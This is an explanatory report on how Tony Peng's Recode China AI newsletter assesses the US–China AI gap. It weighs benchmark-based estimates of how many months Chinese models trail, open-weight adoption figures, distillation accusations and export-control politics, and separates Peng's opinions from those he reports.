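# Tony Peng on the US–China AI gap and competition

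## Who Tony Peng is and which statements are his own

Tony Peng writes Recode China AI, an English-language newsletter about the Chinese artificial intelligence industry. He covers the companies that build large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), their training chips and funding, and Chinese and US policy toward them. He often writes about how far Chinese models trail American ones and whether the gap is shrinking. Anyone who quotes him on this has to check whose opinion a sentence expresses, because he also translates and reports the views of Chinese founders, investors and scientists, and in 2026 he publishes weekly news summaries that an AI agent drafts for him.

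Tony Peng writes *Recode China AI*, a Substack newsletter with free and paid tiers that he bills as a weekly guide to "China's AI breakthroughs, trends, and stories." Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter counted 187 issues in early 2026. In his author's note there, Peng describes himself as "ex-Baidu Global Head of Comms and a former AI reporter." Baidu is a large Chinese technology company that develops the Ernie family of models, so Peng has worked for one of the firms he covers. That history is relevant when he writes about Baidu, as he did in February 2025 on its plan to make Ernie 4.5 open source.

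Interest in his subject rose sharply in January 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), traces the background to two shocks in late 2022: US export controls on the most powerful AI chips in October, and the launch of ChatGPT a month later. Chinese developers hurried to respond. A little over two years later DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. The release shocked investors, and the American chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Besides DeepSeek, the developers that recur in Peng's posts are Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax and ByteDance.

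### The vocabulary of the gap

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. A model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by the fall.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Benchmarks provide much of the evidence on the capability gap, meaning how far Chinese models trail US ones in scores or in months. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that many published scores come from the models' developers, and that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that many leading models performed differently under independent verification.

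Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's own app or programming interface. Many people reserve "open-source" for models that also come with their training data and code, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that few developers go that far. Peng, like much of the industry, often writes "open-source" where "open-weight" would be more exact. Openness also limits a developer's control after release. *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* (2026), a glossary for general readers, includes "abliteration," the removal of a model's safety guardrails, to which open-weight models are vulnerable because their weights are public.

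Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate its reasoning at lower cost. It becomes contentious when the outputs come from a competitor's model. In a typical case, reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the US developer Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of using millions of exchanges with advanced American models as training data.

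### An early post and a later citation

One of Peng's posts concerns a dispute that people sometimes confuse with distillation. In November 2023, a developer on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, found that a new Chinese model called Yi had exactly the same structure as Llama, Meta's open-weight model, except that two tensors (blocks of numbers inside the model) had been renamed. Yi came from 01.AI, AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee's company, which had recently been valued at $1 billion. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023) reports that the developer asked 01.AI to republish the model with names that matched Llama's. The company answered that Yi drew on the industry's best public results and that its design was based on GPT's proven structure.

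The complaint was about the network's architecture, or layout. A lab can adopt a published architecture and still train its own weights from scratch, without using another model's outputs. So while the episode is evidence that a Chinese lab built on an American design, it doesn't by itself indicate that the lab copied what an American model had learned.

Peng's post on the affair suggests that the newsletter was running by about the end of 2023. Meinhardt and colleagues list the newsletter among the source links on the first page of their December 2025 brief, where they write that many Chinese labs initially built on Llama and its architecture. This is a modest sign of his standing. Researchers who follow Chinese AI professionally were willing to use him as a source on part of the industry's history, though that doesn't mean they endorse his estimates of the gap. StratNews Global's *China*,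 an article on anxiety about AI in that country, calls him "a former AI reporter and close watcher of China's tech scene" and relies on him for its account of the public mood.

### Signed analysis

Peng's own opinions are easiest to find in his analysis posts. On January 23, 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1, he published a post on R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 under a title that ends "How Chinese AI Labs Are Closing the Gap with OpenAI's o1." The claim that the gap is closing is Peng's own, not one he attributes to a lab or investor. The title doesn't indicate how large the gap is, so readers need to look at the scores for that.

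Even in this format, much of the text is reporting. One example is Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move* (2026), which Peng wrote before DeepSeek released its V4 model. Michael Spencer had invited him to write it for another newsletter, AI Supremacy, and Peng then updated it for his own. The opening paragraphs consist largely of what others had reported or said. The claim that V4 might beat Claude and ChatGPT on long coding tasks comes from Reuters and The Information, and Peng attributes it to DeepSeek's internal tests "per reporting." Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, forecast that V4 would outperform every existing Chinese open-source model. V4 and R2, the planned successor to R1, had reportedly both been due in the first half of 2025. Peng relays two explanations for the delay and does not choose between them. One is that DeepSeek's chief executive was dissatisfied with the results.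 The other, from the Financial Times, is that attempts to train R2 on Huawei chips had failed repeatedly.

In the middle of the post, Peng interprets DeepSeek's research papers and code. He argues that the lab's designs share one principle, sparsity, which means that the model does only a fraction of the possible computation for each piece of text. DeepSeek's early design had 64 specialized sub-networks, or "experts," and sent each input to six of them. V2 had 160 and V3 had 256, with eight in use at a time. A later technique applied sparsity to attention, the step in which a model weighs every word fragment against the others, by selecting the 2,048 most relevant fragments. Peng uses this history, along with references to a mysterious "Model1" in DeepSeek's published code, to infer what V4 would probably contain. The interpretation is his own, and readers can check it against the papers.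 He makes an error when he writes that the computation attention requires grows exponentially with the length of the text. In the standard design, it grows with the square of the length.

Peng gives his own view in the last two paragraphs, where he switches to the first person. "I believe V4 and R2 will remain among the best open-source LLMs available," he writes, adding that they might narrow the gap with leading proprietary models. He says another shock like the one of early 2025 seems nearly impossible because Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance have all become strong competitors. This forecast is much more cautious than the internal test results near the top of the post. Quoting those results as his opinion would wrongly attribute to him a prediction that V4 would beat the best American models at long coding tasks.

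In the subtitle of Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, an early 2026 post on new models from Z.ai and Alibaba, Peng puts Chinese labs "within three months of top U.S. models." He attributes the figure to nobody else, so it is fair to call it his estimate. But a subtitle is too short to explain a method, and three months can mean different things depending on which models are compared and whether the gap is measured by release dates or by when the models reached equal scores.

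### Translations and reports of Chinese insiders

Some of the most useful material in the newsletter expresses other people's opinions. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, Peng published a translation of the first public interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The interview dates from May 2023, some 20 months before R1 came out, so Liang could not have been commenting on that model.

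Two weeks later, Peng published a post with DeepSeek as "The Next Android of the AI Era" in its title. It covered Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist known for his investments in the social app RedNote and the ride-hailing company Didi. At the end of March, Peng reported on a speech by Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer scientist, under the title "China's AI Looks Vibrant, but It's Fundamentally Chaotic, Scientist Warns." A reader who took both headlines as Peng's own views would think he was enthusiastic about Chinese AI in February and gloomy in March, but he was reporting on two men who differ widely in tone.

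Those two titles name a speaker, but the title of Peng's January 20, 2025 post, "Why More Users Don't Necessarily Lead to Better AI Models," does not, so it looks like his own thesis. Only the subtitle attributes the argument to the chief executive of MiniMax, who had a company strategy to defend.

Peng selects, translates and frames the material in such posts. His choice of whom to present to an English-speaking audience, and when, shows what he finds important but not whether he agrees with them.

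### The weekly digests

Of Peng's formats, the China AI Weekly Digest has the most headlines and the least of his opinion. It sums up a week of news on models, funding, policy, products and research, beginning with three lead stories. In *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, the September 13 digest, Peng (2026) tells readers that the text is "mostly compiled and drafted by an AI agent" working from news outlets, then "fact-checked and edited by me." The same notice appears at the top of the October 11 digest, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), so it describes a regular practice.

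The digest draws on a news feed called China AI Index. For the September issue, the feed tracked 297 stories, of which 204 were in Chinese, 89 were in English and four were "editor picks." The October issue, in a week with a national holiday, drew on 132 stories and no editor picks. This breadth is the digest's main value for English-speaking readers, since so much of the source material is in Chinese.

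Some sentences in the digests sound like an analyst's judgment. Two examples from October are the remarks that the improvements a Chinese company advertised for its new video model "still deserve hands-on testing" and that a reported stock market listing was "a financing plan, not a completed listing." Peng may have added either remark in editing, or the agent may have written it and Peng kept it because he saw nothing wrong with it. The notice covers the whole text and does not show who wrote which line.

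Some traces of the drafting also remain after editing. One lead story of September 13, about Anthropic's charge that Chinese labs had distilled its Claude models, refers to "the three Chinese labs" without naming any. One story linked beneath the item concerns Alibaba and DeepSeek, and another concerns Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the three may not be DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the labs Anthropic had made a similar accusation against earlier in the year.

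### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in two wordings

The same issue contains a more consequential slip about the gap. Its first lead story covers DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters that uses as few as 8 to 16 billion of them (roughly 1.5 to 3 percent) for each word fragment. The story calls the model DeepSeek's "new flagship" and says it "edged out" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on coding and agentic tasks (jobs that a model carries out over many steps with some autonomy) in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. Taken at face value, this means a Chinese model had beaten an American one.

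Later, in the section on models, Peng describes the same release as "the smallest model in its new architecture family" and writes that DeepSeek is "claiming" benchmark wins over the same two competitors. This time the claimed wins are in coding and cybersecurity, and he does not mention Terminal-Bench. Below the item is a link to a South China Morning Post story that also attributes the result to the company, with the words "DeepSeek says."

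A flagship is ordinarily a company's top model, but Flash could be both "flagship" and "smallest" if it was the first of its family to ship and the best model DeepSeek had to offer that week. The digest contains no such explanation. "Edged out" and "claiming" are harder to reconcile, because the writer vouches for the result with "edged out" and leaves that to DeepSeek with "claiming." An author with a settled opinion of the evidence would not do both in one issue. Most likely, the agent drafted the two items from different news stories, and Peng let both wordings through.

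Peng puts his name to the digest and promises to check it, so the inconsistency is a fair criticism of the newsletter's editing, but it is weak evidence of what he believes. Checking a summary against its sources can confirm that DeepSeek published a score and that reputable outlets reported it. Confirming the score itself requires running the benchmark, and Peng does not say in the digest that he or anyone else outside DeepSeek had done so. A careful reader can conclude from the issue only that DeepSeek reported better results than GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on some coding and security tests.

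## How far Chinese models trail: benchmarks and technical reports

When Peng compares a Chinese model with an American one, the claim usually comes from the company that built the Chinese model, as it did in January 2025 and again with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Outside groups have since measured many models from the same labs, so readers can check some of his comparisons.

### The comparisons of 2025

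None of the models Peng wrote about in 2025 is near the frontier now, and his posts about them mainly record how the gap looked at the time.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek introduced R1, and a little over an hour later Moonshot launched Kimi k1.5. Zheng (2025), in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*, reports the companies' claim that some of the week's new models could solve math and coding problems as well as OpenAI's o1. Three days later, Peng's subtitle said without attribution that the two startups "unveiled reasoning models that rival OpenAI's o1." VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* is just as direct about R1. Prices differed far more than claimed performance. According to Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced*, DeepSeek charged 16 yuan per million tokens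 (word fragments) of output, about 3.6% of o1's price.

Independent figures suggest that Peng was roughly right about R1. On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, R1 scores 139.3 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released 11 days later, scores 141.0. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on either score. Peng's title was about closing the gap with o1, which was fair, but o1 was no longer OpenAI's best model. According to Epoch, OpenAI announced its successor, o3, on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out, and the version released in April 2025 scores 146.8. A reader who took o1 for the US frontier would therefore have underestimated the gap.

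In early 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored o1 at 62 and o3-mini at 66 on its own index. VnExpress' *AI race heats up* reports that Artificial Analysis also said nearly a dozen Chinese companies had models as good as or better than the current ones from most US labs. Because that claim covers most US labs rather than all of them, a Chinese company could pass several and still trail OpenAI.

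Peng's next post on a new model, on February 2, introduced Qwen2.5-Max as "Alibaba's Most Powerful AI Model." The phrase ranks it against Alibaba's other models, and neither the title nor the subtitle compares it with an American one.

In March Peng asked whether Manus, an agent from the startup Monica.im, was "the 'DeepSeek Moment' for AI Agents or Just a Claude Wrapper." A wrapper is a product that puts new software around another company's model. He was more careful in his subtitle this time, writing only that Manus "claims to rival" agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company claimed a lead on GAIA, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can browse the web and use software. BGR's *Chinese AI Manus went viral like DeepSeek* relays the claim but says that the test version of Manus failed at most of the tasks people gave it. Co-founder Yichao Ji confirmed that Manus ran on existing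 models, which Xataka On's *Move Over, DeepSeek* identifies as Claude 3.7 and Alibaba's Qwen. If an agent runs partly on Claude, a high GAIA score is partly Anthropic's achievement and can't show that Chinese models have caught up with American ones.

The June 2025 post was about Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on more than 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. In the title, Peng calls it "DeepSeek-R1-Class." R1 was by then five months old and OpenAI had already released o3, so even if that description was accurate, Pangu was some way behind the US frontier. The hardware was more interesting, because Huawei appeared to have trained a very large model without the Nvidia chips that US export controls restrict.

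Later reports about Ascend chips conflict. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* says DeepSeek had to return to Nvidia after the failed attempts to train R2 on Ascend chips. In 2026 a group that included Huawei said it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adjusts a model after the main training run and normally takes much less computing power. Sources also disagree about which chips DeepSeek originally used for V4. AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026) says Huawei and Cambricon chips, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the model probably still relied on Nvidia.

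### How scores become months

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch's index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

To get a figure like this, Epoch first has to put all the models on one scale, although they haven't all been tested on the same benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous commentator who follows benchmarks closely, explains how. Epoch uses item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. The theory assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, C, the benchmark's difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

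expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has a difficulty of slightly under 130 on Anthropic's own version of the index. The method predicts a score just below 50% on it for Claude 3 Opus, based on the model's overall capability, and the model scored 50.4%.

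With everything on one scale, the lag is the time between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model doing so. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on December 1, 2025, and scores 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini scores 144.9 and had been available since April 16, which puts V3.2 about seven and a half months behind. This estimate is imprecise because Epoch's uncertainty range for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the bottom of the range, V3.2 would be level with o3-mini, which was ten months old by then. At the top, it would nearly match xAI's Grok 4, which was less than five months old.

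The newest models in Epoch's data, including V3.2 and GPT-5.2, are from December 2025. The seven-month average therefore does not cover DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, V4.1-Flash or the American models they compete with.

Peng does not estimate the gap in months in his 2025 titles or in the model news in his September and October 2026 digests. His early 2026 estimate of three months is shorter than the smallest gap Epoch had measured in three years. It looks optimistic as an estimate of overall capability, though others in the industry held similar views. In *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, Shen relays a mid-2026 estimate that China was "100 days behind."

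### Three to six months, or eight

DeepSeek released V4 in preview on April 24, 2026, and Peng's forecast that it would be among the best open models held up well. ChinaTalk judged that V4 led the Chinese open models but had not closed the gap with the American closed ones. But Vals AI, an outside tester, gave V4 an average of 63.87% on financial, legal and coding tests, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as well as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches new AI model as funding rumors spread* (2026) reports that result in a summary that Caixin labels as AI-generated.

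DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 was "3 to 6 months behind" the frontier. ChinaTalk quotes the line and adds that "we think it feels further." Labs seldom publish such an admission. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* explains it as either unusual honesty or a wish to lower expectations before outsiders tested the model.

A week later, on May 1, an outside test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4-Pro about eight months behind, according to AI Central. The biggest difference between the two estimates is probably the tests they used. A developer chooses which benchmarks to publish and can tune a model toward well-known ones, deliberately or not. Published questions can also end up in the training data. CAISI used non-public benchmarks, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for them.

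Outsiders can't check whether the questions in a private test were a fair sample. CAISI also belongs to a government that was in open dispute with Chinese labs. On the day V4 came out, the State Department told its embassies to warn other countries about models that copy American ones. Still, the evaluation doesn't seem deliberately hostile. CAISI found V4 more cost-efficient than the most competitive US model on five of seven benchmarks, which hardly helped Washington. CAISI's estimate of eight months is also close to Epoch's long-run average, while the bottom of DeepSeek's range is below Epoch's minimum. CAISI's figure seems the better guide to the gap in overall capability in the spring of 2026, and it is well over twice Peng's three months.

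### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4-Pro. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), says K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, and lists "a noticeable gap in user experience" among the model's limitations.

Moonshot's own scores could have supported a stronger claim. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that the company published, Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, and Fable 5 on 12. But the choice of tests helped K3, since 24 of the 35 covered vision and agentic tasks, and scaling01 found no tests of long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Yet Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*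 that K3 took first place on Arena's Frontend Code leaderboard. A web developer and a research mathematician could therefore both test K3 honestly and reach opposite conclusions about the gap.

Moonshot's footnotes give more reasons for caution. An agentic benchmark tests a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it through the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness and used the best result it could find elsewhere for each rival. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, presumably because a safeguard passed the work to another model. Moonshot concedes that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. On one of Moonshot's in-house tests, 10% of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity guard. Moonshot deserves credit for disclosing all this, but with so many differences in setup,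 a lead of a few points on one of these tests means little.

To convert K3's results into a lag in months, scaling01 used two indexes and three methods. The first method counts the months since the release of the American models just above and just below K3. The second interpolates between those two release dates. The third fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the distance between the lines.

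| Index | Nearest US models | Interpolated | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The estimated gap depends more on the choice of index than on the choice of method. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand and gives 58% to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models. For this reason, scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's as the better measure of general capability. This distinction also helps explain the boldest figure in the press. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* reports that K3 had cut the gap to "a matter of weeks," which is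 plausible for everyday office and coding work.

The Epoch row looks more precise than it is. K3's score on that index, 155.5, is scaling01's own preliminary calculation, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have been gaining about 14 to 18 points a year, so that range covers around three months of progress.

All of these lags also count from the day a company releases or announces a model, which is later than the day it has one. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Axios noted that when K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American labs hold theirs back longer, partly because their safety testing is more thorough, and that this might add another month to the real gap between the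 labs.

### The evidence from the fall of 2026

In September, DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol was released. If the result is right, DeepSeek overtook a leading American model on this test after a much shorter lag than any of the overall estimates for V4. But Moonshot's comparison mixed harnesses on Terminal-Bench, among other tests, and Peng's digest doesn't give DeepSeek's scores or setup, so we can't tell how much of the lead is due to the model. The win over K3, another Chinese model, has no bearing on the gap with the United States.

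The call for hands-on testing in Peng's October digest would also fit this case, though it concerned a video model, Shengshu's Vidu Q4 Preview. The phrase "claims to rival" in his Manus subtitle and the word "claiming" in one of his two items on V4.1-Flash are similar cautions. All three concern who is vouching for a result. In the model news of the two digests, he doesn't discuss private tests, differences between harnesses or unreleased American models. Items of one or two sentences leave little room for that, and he is not best known for writing about measurement. In July, on the Sinica podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo recommended Peng's newsletter for its analysis of "the application side of China's AI industry."

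Other evidence since K3 suggests that the US lead has shrunk but not disappeared. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports an August Bloomberg analysis in which the top American systems were still ahead on benchmarks, but by a narrowing margin. At the end of September, Anthropic's security researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), reported results from giving several models 100 tasks in exploiting software flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completely took over the program's control flow in 4% of its attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than six months earlier, did so in 6%. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

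That is faster than scaling01 had projected for overall capability. scaling01 extended each lab's trend line and expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview around December 23, 2026, and Z.ai around December 31, more than eight months after Anthropic announced the model. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Tang Jie of Z.ai made a similar prediction in June, saying that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on one dangerous skill, in a small test that a competitor ran, and its overall level could still be well below that of Mythos.

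The latest estimate of the overall capability gap in months is still scaling01's from July, which puts K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Such estimates go out of date quickly. K3 was roughly level with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in early February, so if no Chinese lab had improved on K3 by early December, the lag would have grown to about ten months. DeepSeek and Z.ai have released new models since July, and the current lag depends on how far above K3 those models would score.

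## Open-weight adoption and the idea of an AI race

A model several months behind the frontier is still good enough for many jobs. If it is also cheap and anyone can download it, it may attract more users than a better model. Peng has covered the wide adoption of such models since early 2025, and much of the American worry about Chinese AI now concerns this adoption.

### DeepSeek's 100 million downloads

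On February 27, 2025, just over five weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Peng published a post calling the episode "China's ChatGPT Moment." In the subtitle, he credits the startup with 100 million downloads and says it forced China's technology giants into a rethink.

Zhang (2025) also gives a figure of 100 million, but for users, and says DeepSeek reached it in seven days. Download and user counts can differ a lot, since one person can install the app on two phones or use only the website. Both figures almost certainly refer to DeepSeek's chat service, which runs on the company's own servers. They are good evidence of public curiosity, but they don't show how many developers had downloaded the weights to build on.

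Other reporting supports Peng's account of the pressure. According to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (2025), other Chinese companies struggled to keep up with DeepSeek's pace. ByteDance was expanding its AI work aggressively, and Tencent was short of processors. Baidu's plan to open Ernie 4.5 is also consistent with this pressure, though companies seldom admit which rival made them change their plans.

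On February 9, Peng published a comparison of DeepSeek with Android by the investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu. Google lets phone makers use Android's code for free, and the system now runs most of the world's smartphones, although Apple earns far more from the iPhone. The analogy suggests that other companies would build on DeepSeek's open model by default, whether or not it is the best one. The analogy is weaker on control, because Google keeps some control over Android phones through its app store and services, while a company that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights never has to deal with DeepSeek again.

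By the fall of 2026, Peng's digests (which an AI agent drafts) treat foreign use of Chinese open models as an established fact. In the October 11 issue, Peng tells readers that Chinese labs "have made open weights central to their international reach." The comment accompanies news of an open model that Reflection, a US company backed by Nvidia, was positioning against Chinese competitors. The same issue reports that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, called open source Europe's best opportunity in AI, and notes that this advice suits a company trying to distribute Qwen worldwide.

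A month earlier, Peng had included a Chinese report that Perplexity, an American AI search company, had built a local agent on Qwen3.8 "rather than a US model." If "local" means that the agent runs on the customer's own machine, Perplexity needed a model it could download, which ruled out Claude and the closed GPT models. Perplexity would then have chosen Qwen only over other open models, which is a commercial success for Alibaba but a narrower one than the wording suggests.

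### What downloads, tokens and revenue measure

Meinhardt and colleagues put openness, alongside performance, near the top of what developers consider when choosing a model. The best-known evidence that developers are choosing Chinese models is a study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 15.86%, a lead of 1.24 percentage points. Together they made up only a third of downloads.

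A download is a request for a model's files. An automated system that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people. Small models that run on a laptop do well on this measure. Closed models aren't counted, so the comparison leaves out the strongest American models and compares many of China's best with the ones that US companies release openly.

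Tokens are closer to actual use, because they measure how much text a model reads and writes. OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to hundreds of models, published a study of its traffic in December 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open models handled as little as 1.2% of its weekly tokens in late 2024. A year later they reached almost 30% in some weeks, and the average over the period was about 13%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who switch between models and compare prices, so Chinese models probably do better there than in the market as a whole. The figures also exclude people who run models on their own hardware or buy access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts don't show how many people use a model either, since one coding agent running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people asking simple questions.

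Revenue depends on price as well as use. In the Brookings Institution podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), the MIT researcher R. David Edelman says that US companies privately admit to being uncomfortable with Chinese open models but use them anyway because they cost 5% as much as American ones. If Chinese models handled 30% of the tokens on a service and charged one-twentieth of what the others charge, they would collect about 2% of the revenue. At a quarter of the price, which is closer to the difference analysts gave for DeepSeek V4, they would collect about 10%.

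Open weights lower the developer's share further, because a customer who runs the model independently may pay the developer nothing. A lab can still build a sizable business this way. In September, Moonshot was aiming for about $2 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, according to Peng's digest. *Better Models Aren't Enough* (Lucia, 2026) describes competition within China as turning toward cost, products and paying users.

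The download and token shares above predate V4, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, wrote in April 2026 that Chinese models had more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones, but didn't say how many more. His essay, in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), also shows why a lead in adoption doesn't imply a lead in capability. Horowitz believes that US models are ahead and that "second-best models carry enormous competitive value" when they are cheap and open. He expects this to matter most in poorer countries, where people can realistically choose only among the tools they can afford.

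### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials also complain that Chinese labs trained these models partly on the outputs of American ones. In late January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's new AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. A few days later, Peng introduced a post on the affair as a discussion of DeepSeek's "potential use of OpenAI outputs," which was appropriately cautious given how little evidence was public.

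In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to every possible next word. Quanta Magazine points out that outsiders can't access these in a closed model like o1, so this form of distillation was not possible. Outsiders can only prompt the model and train on its answers, and it is hard to prove from the finished product that they did. By 2025 the web was full of text written by ChatGPT, so a model could pick up its habits even if nobody had set out to copy it.

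A company that sells access to a model has better evidence, because it can see who is sending the prompts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In CFR's collection, Horowitz attributes both totals to DeepSeek alone. DeepSeek is the most famous of the three labs, but Anthropic had attributed by far the fewest exchanges to it, about 150,000 or around 1%, and most of the rest to MiniMax. The numbers come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect.

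Congress and the White House took up the charge in April. On April 16, a House committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge." According to White's *Eight Days in China*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22, which would restrict foreign use of American frontier models for distillation. The White House made a formal accusation on April 23, and DeepSeek released V4 the next day. Jessica Brandt, also at CFR, proposed sanctioning the labs responsible and restricting their access to US suppliers. White objects that many of the labs' models are open ones that American companies use, so the restrictions would hurt Americans at least as much as the Chinese labs.

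In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by three Chinese labs that "routed millions of user queries through Claude" to collect training data. If so, the labs were collecting answers to real customers' questions. Such data is good training material because it reflects what people want from a model.

Peng's digest attributes each claim to its source. Anthropic makes the accusation, US officials call the alleged conduct "industrial-scale" theft, and Beijing rejects the allegations and warns of retaliation. The item omits Anthropic's published evidence, Beijing's reasons for the denial and any reply from the labs. Peng writes that Washington "quickly amplified" the accusation two weeks before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, which hints at a political motive without stating one. These few sentences aren't enough to establish Peng's own verdict on the dispute.

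Analysts disagree about how much the labs gained from distillation. Chris McGuire, the third CFR author, thinks it saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) disputes the common view that Chinese progress would stall without access to American models. Beren accepts that frontier outputs are an excellent and efficient way to start a model off on reasoning, but thinks they are far from the main driver of the labs' progress. No figures for the savings or training records from Chinese labs are public, so both views are informed guesses. The answer matters for the capability gap because a lab that depends on copying can follow the frontier closely but will struggle to pass it.

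### Export controls and the race

Members of the Trump administration describe AI as a contest that the United States is winning comfortably and must not lose. In clips that Brookings played in June 2026, Trump says the country is leading China "by a lot," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially," and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warns against losing "the AI arms race." Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, many people in Washington and Silicon Valley had expected China to take many months, perhaps more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos, but K3 made them think it could happen soon.

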